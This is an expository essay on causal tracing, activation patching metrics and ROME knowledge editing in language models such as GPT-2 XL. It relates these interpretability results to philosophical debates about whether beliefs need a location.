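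The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.5 percentage points, and restoring one state near layer 15 recovered 6.5 of them, or about 35%, bringing the probability to 15.0%. The paper's main text gives a larger recovery for the same state, 8.7 points out of 18.6, or 47%. The 15.0% comes from the appendix, which gives the same figure for restoring a group of MLP layers. The MLP figure agrees with the main text, so the single-state figure may be a mistake.

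Restoring states at the last token of the prompt also had a strong effect in the late layers, as expected, because the prediction is computed from them. The surprising finding was the earlier site, at the end of the subject's name. To see which component mattered there, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, this recovered at most 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. They also froze the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted condition and found that restoring a state from the lowest layers no longer helped. From this they inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

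### How the facts were chosen

To find facts that GPT-2 XL knew, Meng and colleagues gave the model the opening of a factual sentence and let it continue, always taking the most likely token. If the first capitalised word it wrote was the right answer, they kept the fact and used all the text before the answer as the prompt. For example, if the model had continued "The capital of Australia is" with "the city of Canberra", the prompt would have become "The capital of Australia is the city of".

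The model had therefore already generated any function words that came before the answer, and the right answer was always the most likely next token. This removes the main reason GPT-2 gives famous capitals a low probability, which is its tendency to start the phrase with "the". The right answer's average probability was still only 27.0%. The rest may have been split between wrong answers and other continuations, but the average doesn't show how much went to each. On the best-guess view of belief, being the most likely token might be enough for a belief, while a Lockean with a threshold above one half would deny that the model has a belief in many of these cases.

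Letting the model write part of its own prompt also had side effects. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, inspected a standard set of 1,209 such prompts and found eight that contain the word "not". One says that a medical association's expertise is "not in the field of", yet "medicine" is marked as the correct answer. Other prompts give the answer away, such as one that says an athlete plays the sport of "ice". For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the expected answer more likely, so the model wasn't producing that answer from a memory of the subject.

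### A trace with no decisive site

Meng and colleagues give one example they call a typical low-confidence trace. The model has to name a musician's instrument, and restoring MLP layers at the musician's name doesn't bring back the answer, "piano", at any depth. The state that matters most is at the word "performing", elsewhere in the prompt. They suggest that the model used that word to guess that the person might play piano.

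In some other examples, the decisive site was in the subject's name but before its last token. It was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player, and mainly "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. "Madame" suggests a Frenchwoman, and Paris is a good guess for where a Frenchwoman died, so this trace may also show a guess, even though its decisive site is in the subject's name.

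Finding no site is harder to interpret than finding one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back while everything else stays corrupted. If an answer needs two states at once, restoring either one alone does nothing. The opposite experiment, which copies a corrupted state into the clean run, tests whether the state is necessary, so it would find both. But if either state is enough on its own, restoring will find both and the opposite experiment will find neither. The trace for a pianist whose name spans several tokens could therefore be flat because the model never learned the instrument or because it needs all the tokens together.

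Low probability also makes a site harder to see. If the right answer has a probability of 0.12 in the clean run and 0.02 in the corrupted one, restoring a single state can normally recover at most 0.10. A state that recovers a third of the loss adds only about 0.03, which is easy to miss on a chart scaled for confident answers.

### Three ways to score a patch

Meng and colleagues scored each restoration by the right answer's probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this score with the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and with a score based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, here from the clean run's:

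D = Σ p(clean) × ln( p(clean) / p(other run) )

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and D is zero when the two distributions are identical. A patch scores well if it reduces D.

Suppose the clean run gives the usual invented distribution after "The capital of Australia is", with 0.12 for Canberra, 0.09 for Sydney and 0.03 for Melbourne. Noise lowers these to 0.02, 0.015 and 0.005. A researcher then tries two patches on different states. For simplicity, the probabilities of all the other tokens stay in the same proportions to one another throughout.

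| Run | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra's logit lead over Sydney | KL divergence from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| "Name a city" patch | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0 |
| "Canberra, not Sydney" patch | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 2.17 | 0.35 |

The "name a city" patch raises Canberra's probability sixfold, so a trace scored by probability would show a bright spot at that state. But the patch only restores the tendency to write a city's name, leaving Canberra's lead over Sydney unchanged. The "Canberra, not Sydney" patch adds only 0.015 to Canberra's probability, less than a sixth of what the first patch adds, but makes Canberra almost nine times as probable as Sydney. Scored by KL divergence, the first patch is an improvement and the second is damage, because KL divergence measures the distance from the clean run, which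 didn't clearly favour either city.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar reason for trusting the logit difference most. A model may have one mechanism that determines whether the next token is a name and another that determines which name. A name's probability depends on both mechanisms, but the logit difference between two names leaves out the first. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a model that had to pick the right one of two names had an average logit difference of about 3.5, making the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Canberra's lead over Sydney is only 0.29.

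The same change in a logit can also produce a large or small change in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a rise of 9.22 in the logit. By symmetry, so does going from 0.0001% to 1%. A state could therefore raise an unlikely answer's logit a great deal and hardly show up on a chart of probabilities.

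The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong one's goes down. A patch that only disrupts the network tends to lower the logit of whichever answer was ahead, so it can raise the difference when the wrong answer was ahead. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both logits and probabilities, partly because comparing them separates changes specific to the answers from shifts across the whole vocabulary.

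The result also depends on which wrong answer the researcher compares with the right one. If the corrupted prompt names Italy instead of Australia, the natural comparison is between Canberra and Rome. A patch that restores the information that the sentence is about Australia will raise the probability of Canberra relative to Rome, but it may raise the probability of Sydney just as much. The researcher has to compare Canberra with Sydney to learn whether the model distinguishes Australia's capital from its largest city.

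### Noise, other subjects and groups of layers

Zhang and Nanda repeated the causal tracing of GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. The pairs let them replace one subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. Both methods remove the original subject, but replacing it leaves a sentence like those in the model's training data.

When the researchers corrupted the subject with noise, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token produced a clear peak near layer 16. When they replaced the subject instead, the peak was barely visible, whether they measured probability or the logit difference. Across different sizes of layer group, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

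Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as hiding the subject. In a separate task, GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and in clean runs an average of 0.58 of their attention went to that name. When noise corrupted the second "John", 0.26 went to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one, so the noise had disturbed the copying mechanism as well as the information it uses. They don't conclude that peaks found with noise are illusions, and in some arithmetic tasks replacing tokens gave the sharper peak.

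The results also depend on the amount of noise. Meng and colleagues found that noise much weaker than their usual level hardly lowered the right answer's probability, so a patch had little to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the model can sometimes still find the answer when the noise is only slightly below that level.

The choice of metric changed how much the subject's last token seemed to matter. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects at that token over all layers and divided the sum by the effects at the subject's middle tokens.

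| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token was well ahead under both methods when scored by probability, but slightly ahead or behind when scored by logit difference. Some of the concentration at the last token may therefore come from states that raise the answer along with its rivals, as in the "name a city" patch, though the nonlinear relation between logits and probabilities could also explain part of it.

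Causal tracing scored by probability can also miss states that work against the right answer. If corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 0.03, such a state can lower it by at most another 0.03. For this reason, tracing missed a head known to push against the right name in the task with the names. The right answers to low-confidence facts start with probabilities close to zero, so scoring by probability is poorly suited to finding the states that lower them.

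Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several MLP layers together had a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one separately. The joint effect was 1.40 times that sum for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or a restored group may block corrupted information that would otherwise get through between its members. Meng and colleagues restored layers 13 to 22 together to get the peak they report at MLP layer 17, so the peak measures the effect of the whole group.

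### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has learned where she was born or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues argue that earlier tracing studies mixed these cases by keeping every correct answer. They used three tests to sort predictions into four scenarios.

A prediction must first be an answer of the right type, so "the", "a" and "with" don't count. It must also be confident, meaning that it appears among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the same question. Finally, it must not rest on a shortcut. To check for this, the researchers looked for answers that overlap with the subject's name, asked the model in which country or city a person's name was common, and replaced the subject with "he", "she" or "it" to see whether the prompt alone suggested the answer.

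| Scenario | How Saynova and colleagues selected it | Example and prediction | Trace in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the": "book" | No single distinctive site early on; the last token matters in late layers |
| Guesswork | Obscure subjects; the answer is in the top three for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" (in fact Berlin) | Peak at the prompt's last token, in late layers |
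| Heuristics | Invented subjects; a confident answer with one detected shortcut | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": "Japan" | Several peaks of similar height |
| Exact recall | Well-known subjects; a correct and confident answer with no detected shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" | Clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token |

Confidence here means agreement between wordings, so it doesn't require a high probability. Canberra comes second to "the" in the invented distribution, but it would pass the test if it stayed in the top three under five wordings. This is close to what a dispositionalist would ask for. The test is lenient, though, because two cities that swapped first and second place from one wording to the next could both pass.

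When the researchers mixed the last three scenarios in about equal numbers, the average trace again showed the mid-layer peak that Meng and colleagues had found. Only about a third of the mixture was exact recall, so someone who saw only the average would have wrongly concluded that guesses and shortcuts also produce the peak.

Saynova and colleagues then applied their filters to the standard 1,209 prompts. They found 510 that likely rest on shortcuts: 335 where the prompt alone suggested the answer, 155 where the person's name did, and 20 with both. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "MacApp, a product created by" with "Apple", a likely guess for almost any software. About 478 prompts might involve exact recall. Some of those could still be lucky guesses, because the test for confidence can't be run on a set with only one wording for each fact.

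The filters can detect that a shortcut was available, but not whether the model used it. For example, GPT-2 XL may have learned that a particular Giuseppe is Italian and also associate the name with Italy. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the filters also missed some shortcuts. To limit both problems, they used invented subjects for the heuristics group, since the model can't have memorised anything about them, and popular subjects for the exact recall group.

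The contrast was also less clear in Llama 2 than in GPT-2 XL. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 generally gave the same results, but in their guesses the mid-layer site at the subject had a slightly stronger effect than the late site at the last token. A peak at the subject is therefore not a reliable sign of exact recall in every model. It may only show that the model used the subject's name, which it can also do when guessing where a band comes from.

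### Does low probability change the trace?

Averages in percentage points give confident answers more weight. Suppose one fact falls from 0.90 to 0.10 under noise and a patch brings it back to 0.50, while another falls from 0.12 to 0.02 and the same kind of patch brings it back only to 0.03. The average gain is 0.205, nearly all of it from the first fact. Saynova and colleagues therefore divided each gain by the probability that the noise had removed:

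normalised effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / |P(clean) − P(corrupted)|

The two facts now score 50% and 10%, and count equally in the average of 30%. Normalising weakened the mixed trace's peak at the subject, as one would expect if the peak came mainly from the most probable answers. But the division is unreliable when noise barely lowers the answer's probability. If the probability drops only from 0.12 to 0.115, a chance rise of 0.005 counts as complete recovery, so Saynova and colleagues capped the score at 100% in either direction.

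The paper's main results come from tracing the most probable predictions in each scenario. Tracing the least probable ones showed larger effects at the last token of the prompt. The paper offers two explanations. Its test for confidence may have let in predictions that weren't confident, or models may work differently when the answer's probability is low. If the second explanation is right, the best-known result about factual recall may not extend to answers like the invented model's Canberra.

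Park and Jo (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo traced two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary chat models of similar size, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. From the 1,209 standard facts, they kept those each model got right and grouped them by the right answer's probability in the clean run. The table shows the highest share of the lost probability that restoration at the subject's last token recovered, with the number of facts in brackets.

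| Clean probability | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% (36) | 21% (53) | 84% (53) | 34% (109) |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78% (73) | 14% (66) | 77% (100) | 35% (66) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% (283) | 49% (56) | 93% (36) | 67% (37) |

Park and Jo divided each model's facts into thirds by probability. The peak was highest in the most confident third, but in all three it was at the subject's last token, in the early to middle layers. In the two ordinary models, even right answers with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 depended heavily on that site. The diffusion models had weaker peaks at every level of probability. LLaDA was more confident on average than Qwen2.5 (0.54 against 0.49) but had a much lower peak, so confident answers don't always come with a sharp peak.

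These results make it unlikely that low probability by itself removes the site at the subject. They don't contradict Saynova and colleagues, whose low-probability sample included wrong guesses and came from older models. Park and Jo traced only right answers that were the model's top prediction, and they left facts below 0.1 out of this comparison because the division becomes unstable. Their facts also come from the set in which GPT-2 XL can probably use a shortcut on 510 prompts. Since they scored restoration by probability, a site that recovered 84% of the loss might have restored the right answer's closest rivals as well.

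### Other models traced in 2026

Researchers are still applying the three-run procedure to new kinds of model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes causal tracing as a central framework for interpreting models, and *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies it to SpiritLM, which handles both speech and text. Two of the 2026 studies are more relevant to low-confidence answers.

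Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, traced two mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers added noise to the subject and restored expert outputs at the last token of the prompt. They scored the result by the logit difference between the right answer and a substitute. For the location of Virginia State Route 33, for example, they compared Virginia with Milan.

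In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a base model with 48 layers, restoring the whole expert block at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. One frequently used expert accounted for 0.46 of this, or about half. Lu and colleagues ran the check that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend and found that 0.39 of the 0.46 came from a rise in the right answer's logit and only 0.07 from a fall in the substitute's. Patching in the same expert's output from a different fact changed the logit difference by only −0.03, so the original patch did more than restore a general fact-completing state.

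Yet restoring this expert never made the right answer the top prediction, though it raised that answer's probability in 67.2% of cases. In Mixtral, the other model, no single expert stood out, but the pair of experts that the model had selected did better on average than other pairs. Lu and colleagues state that these effects don't identify where knowledge is stored. They used the logit difference, which avoids the "name a city" problem only if the substitute is a plausible alternative. A model with no information about where the road runs could still give Virginia a higher logit than Milan, because the road's name contains the answer.

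Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, substituted another subject's activations instead of adding noise. For each of 2,000 facts per model, they looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the original subject for the model to answer. With "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let a few layers process "Angela Merkel" and gave the layers in between the activations for "Bill Gates". If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the layers in between to process "Angela Merkel".

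On average, Llama 3.1 8B needed no further processing of the subject after layer 4.6, and Qwen3 8B needed none after layer 8.0. The sets of necessary steps contained about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors, and many sets skipped layers. For about 80% of facts in each model, the search also found an alternative set, usually longer and deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues are unsure whether the models use these alternatives in normal operation. If they do, a peak in a trace marks one of several sufficient routes, and switching that route off might not change the answer.

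The study measured whether the right answer ranked first. A route that left "German" at 0.30 and "English" at 0.29 would count as much as one that gave "German" 0.95. The study also included only facts that the model already answered correctly, so it can't show whether a weakly held answer has fewer routes, or routes that lead to different answers.

### The experiment that is still missing

Suppose a trace of the Canberra sentence shows a strong site at "Australia". That site would help cause the model to write "Canberra", which is the kind of causal role the representational view requires. But the trace wouldn't show what the site represents. It could represent Canberra as the capital, or only that the sentence is about Australia, in which case something else would determine the choice between Canberra and Sydney. The score wouldn't be a credence either, because it measures how much one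 state influences a token. Restoring that state could recover 35% of the lost probability both in a model that is nearly certain and in one that is guessing. A dispositionalist would add that a trace describes the causes of a single response.

None of these studies compared a low-probability right answer with the most likely wrong answer for the same subject. A researcher could do this by taking a recent base model and collecting several hundred facts for which it gives the right answer a probability between 0.05 and 0.20, whether or not that answer ranks first. The set should include facts where the right answer has nearly all the probability among the candidates and facts where it is nearly tied with a wrong one. For "The capital of Australia is", the corrupted prompt could be "The capital of Italy is". The researcher would then record the logits of Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Rome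 after each restoration, along with the total probability of function words.

Suppose that with "Italy" in the prompt, Canberra and Sydney are both very unlikely, but Sydney is three times as probable because people write about it more. Canberra's logit lead over Sydney is −1.10. If restoring a state at "Australia" raises the lead to 0.29, its value in the clean run, the state has added 1.39, which multiplies Canberra's probability relative to Sydney's by four. The model's slight preference for Canberra would then come from a fairly strong effect favouring the capital, which outweighs a tendency to write "Sydney". If both cities gain on Rome but the lead stays at −1.10, the state has contributed information about the country but not about its capital.

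"Australia" is a single token, so restoring it before the first layer would restore the original question. The researcher would have to freeze the later MLP layers at that token, as Meng and colleagues did, and find the layer at which the restored state favours Canberra without further look-up there. Restoring one layer at a time would avoid the exaggerated peaks that come from restoring groups of layers.

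As a last step, the researcher could copy the same state into another sentence, "Most foreign ambassadors to Italy live in the city of", in place of the state at "Italy". If this also raised the probability of Canberra relative to Sydney, the model would be using the state in something like an inference, and a low probability in the original sentence would be a poor reason to deny that the model represents Canberra as the capital. If the state favoured Canberra only after "The capital of", it would more likely be part of a memorised phrase.

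## Whether a belief must have a location

A researcher who says a model stores a fact in layer 15 could mean that the weights there encode it, so it lasts from one prompt to the next. The researcher could also mean that the activations there carry the fact while the model reads a particular prompt, or that a change made there would alter the model's answer. These can be different layers, so a change in one can alter the answer without touching the weights that encode the fact in another. Causal tracing tests only whether activations carry a fact, but researchers have used its results to choose which weights to change.

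Philosophers were asking whether a belief needs a place of its own long before anyone traced a language model.

### Separate beliefs and shared weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that our everyday idea of belief requires separate internal states, each with its own content and effects. For example, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys were in the refrigerator. We also assume that only some of a person's beliefs are at work at any moment. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we expect there to be a fact about which of these beliefs led him to that conclusion.

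Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to show that a network might have no such states. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to give an output above 0.9 for ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". It also classified some new sentences correctly, including "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. Every classification used many of the same weights, and each weight helped to encode many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's encoding of one sentence played a part in how it classified another.

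They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new sentence. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained separately on identical sentences can also end up with very different weights. Training Network A on one more sentence and seeing which weights had to change would be more informative, and is close to what researchers now do when they edit a language model.

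The paper concludes that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, doesn't. For a language model, we only need to know whether the model's own weights encode facts in this overlapping way, not how human memory works.

### Replies to the argument

A network might encode its facts separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the rest of the text intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that one was likely.

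Other critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activation in the hidden units when the network processes the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the pattern vanishes when the network processes something else, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. Treating the belief as a lasting tendency to produce the pattern avoids this problem. But the same weights produce all of a network's tendencies, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that one tendency was active in an inference and another was not.

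Andy Clark tried to identify the active beliefs without looking for separate parts. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich explains the proposal using the example of someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. This person would have called even without believing that cats have fur, but not without believing that there had been a crash, so only the belief about the crash caused the call. Stich objects that the test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. Clouseau may have relied on what he knew about the train, but if he hadn't known it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Language models may present the same difficulty, since most of the facts that Hochman and colleagues tested had more than one sufficient set of layers.

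One can also deny that everyday talk about belief makes any claim about internal structure. On Dennett's view, beliefs are patterns in behaviour, so no discovery about a network's weights could show that a system with the right behaviour lacks them. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* adds that a science can fail to vindicate an everyday idea without refuting it. Quantum physics, for example, doesn't include tables and chairs among its basic objects, but this doesn't mean there are none.

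Stich himself later doubted the last step of the argument. If common sense is wrong to think that beliefs are separate states, we could conclude that there are no beliefs, or that beliefs exist but we were mistaken about them, as astronomers before Copernicus were mistaken about the planets. Stich now thinks there may be no correct choice between these conclusions. His doubt seems right for language models too. If nobody ever finds a separate state for Canberra, that will count against one theory of belief, but it won't show by itself that the model has no beliefs.

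### Beliefs that nobody stored

Most people believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, although they have never considered it. The blog post *zebras dont wear overcoats* (2015) credits the example to a 1977 work by Dennett. It would be odd to suppose that each of us has a separate record of this fact and another of the fact that zebras don't wear hats.

Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations, including William Lycan, have distinguished core beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit beliefs, which it can quickly derive from the core ones. A model might store the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital and tacitly believe that Hobart isn't. A search for where it stores the fact about Hobart would then fail, even though the model has the belief.

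Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, argues that this distinction between stored and tacit beliefs creates more problems than it solves. In his example, Cynthia believes that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She also believes that there is cheap beer in the kitchen and that there are at least three bottles in the usual place. If such beliefs can vary in nine respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them. Storing even 1% would take ten million representations for one minor fact about her kitchen. So nearly all of her beliefs must be tacit, even though stored beliefs were supposed to be the normal case.

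Being able to derive a claim easily isn't enough for believing it either. If you know that a number is divisible by 3 only when its digits add up to a multiple of 3, you can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3. But you probably didn't believe it until you did the sum. Schwitzgebel adds that no evidence from cognitive science supports a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and that it is hard to see how anyone could test for one in people. Researchers have better access to language models, because they can alter a supposed core belief and see which other answers change.

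The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative view, that the mind represents things the way a map does. A map that shows a mountain north of a river also shows the mountain's distance from the coast and the direction from it to an oasis. Moving the mountain on the map changes all of these relations at once, and no separate part of the map records any one distance. If a model represented countries and capitals in a similar way, it might represent that Canberra is the capital of Australia without storing that fact in a location of its own.

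### Editing a single fact

Causal tracing led Meng and colleagues to a method for changing one fact at a time, which they called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It changes a single matrix in one MLP layer. They treat this matrix, W, as a memory that receives a vector called a key and returns a vector called a value. The key, k\*, is what the matrix receives when the model reads the last token of the subject's name. The researchers find a new value, v\*, that makes the model give the answer they want, and then change the matrix so that this key produces this value:

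new W = W + (v\* − W k\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the researchers want and the one the matrix now returns. The rest of the formula determines how much of this difference to add for each incoming key. For k\*, it adds the whole difference, so the matrix returns v\*. C describes how keys vary across a large sample of text and helps keep the change small for other common keys.

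Suppose keys have only two numbers and C has no effect. If the key for "Australia" is (1, 0), a key of (0, 1) gets none of the change and a key of (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of it. The edit therefore affects other subjects to the extent that their keys resemble Australia's.

ROME gives some support to both sides of the argument about Network A. It can change the answer to one question without retraining the model, which makes facts look more separable than Ramsey and colleagues expected. But it usually does this by slightly altering nearly every number in the matrix, and those numbers also help produce answers about other subjects. The fact would therefore be separate only in the way that a sentence scattered across a computer's memory is separate.

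Sometimes an edit to one fact damages the model's predictions in general. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose fiftyfold. Earlier researchers had found that this can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because the denominator in ROME's formula becomes very small and the edit becomes enormous. The damage is therefore better evidence about the method than about how the model encodes facts about China.

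### Does tracing show where to edit?

If causal tracing found the weights that encode a fact, edits should work best where the trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model completed correctly and used ROME to replace each answer with a false one, trying nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

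rewrite score = (P(false answer) after − P(false answer) before) / (1 − P(false answer) before)

The average edit score was 99% at layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Yet for many facts the trace was strongest well away from layer 6, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well where the trace was stronger, contrary to what would be expected if tracing showed where to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

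| Information used to predict an edit's success | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| Strength of the trace at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect ROME's high success rate, since there is little variation for the trace to explain when nearly every edit succeeds. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and the trace never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in edit success. The relationship was strongest when they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, the same condition that tracing uses.

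They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change would alter the answer. A successful edit to a layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

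This reply defends tracing but weakens a common argument about where models store facts. Researchers often argue that a fact is stored in a particular place by changing that place and showing that the model's answer changes. If the same change would have worked in most other layers, its success is little evidence that the fact is stored in the chosen layer.

### Three wordings, three peaks

A stable location should also stay the same when the wording changes. Benz and colleagues traced rewordings of two facts in GPT-2 XL.

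| Prompt | Answer | Layer where the trace peaked |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | Paris | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | Paris | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | Paris | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | Seattle | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | Seattle | 14 |

Someone using these traces to choose which layer to edit would get three different layers for the Eiffel Tower. However, Benz and colleagues chose the prompts to demonstrate software, and two facts can't show how common such shifts are. A shift of a few layers may also mean little. If each point represents ten restored layers, as in Meng and colleagues' MLP traces, even the groups around layers 12 and 20 overlap slightly.

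Prompts with different peaks may still share a representation. The information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris could enter the residual stream once and remain there for many layers, and the wording might only affect when later attention heads read it. To test this, a researcher could save the state at "Tower" from one of these prompts and insert it into another, in place of the state at the end of "Space Needle". If the model then wrote "Paris" for every pair of wordings, the prompts would share a representation even though their peaks differ.

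### What an edit leaves unchanged

Benz and colleagues also changed Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany by editing layer 17. Before the edit, the logit lens showed nothing related to South Africa among the ten most likely tokens until "Cape" appeared at layer 39, and "South" became the most likely token at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was already the most likely token at layer 24. They conclude that the model doesn't process the new answer the way it processed the old one. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit added a strong push towards "Germany" instead of rewriting what the model had learned about Musk.

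The formula also suggests that a ROME edit will work in only one direction. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that "The capital of Australia is" leads to "Sydney". The change takes effect when the model processes "Australia" and produces the matching key. "Sydney is the capital of" doesn't contain that word, so the edited matrix may give almost the same output as before. Ma, Gu and colleagues found in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (2023) that edited models recalled new facts well in the direction of the edit but very poorly in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that ordinary training can have the same result, so failing a reversed question doesn't by itself distinguish an edited fact from one the model learned from text.

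A better test is whether editing one fact also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, if Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, he is also Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) ran this test with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The editing methods they tried did not consistently change the related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

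*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models believe facts that researchers implant. The tests measured whether a model used the fact in distantly related tasks, maintained it when challenged, and represented it internally as it does real knowledge. Edits to particular weights did poorly. Training on many invented documents that treated the fact as true often did well, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. The most belief-like results therefore came from a method that doesn't target a particular location in the model. One would expect this if believing a fact depends on many connections to other facts, since training on varied documents can build those connections and editing one matrix mostly can't.

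### Can a model store two answers?

Of the probability the invented model assigns to cities, it gives half to Canberra and three-eighths to Sydney. The model may have one internal state that represents Australia's capital as uncertain. Or it may have learned "Canberra" from atlases and "Sydney" from mistaken writers, with the two answers competing whenever it completes the sentence.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts deliberately. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that changed one detail, such as the person's university. For each of four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, they trained one copy on all the biographies and another on a set without the contradictions.

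In GPT-2 XL, the logit lens showed both copies becoming more certain of the next token until layer 40 of 48. The copy without contradictions continued towards an entropy of 0, which means complete certainty. In the other copy, entropy rose again towards 1, which means an even split between two answers if entropy is measured in bits. The other models showed the same late divergence. GPT-2's late shift towards function words can't explain this divergence, because the two copies differ only in what they learned about these people.

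Pham and colleagues then looked for attention heads that supported only one of the two answers. They took cases in which the model gave the answer from the second biography, switched off the heads that supported only that answer, and counted how often the model changed to the other answer. They repeated the test with conflicts about real subjects, which they created by training the models on altered versions of real facts.

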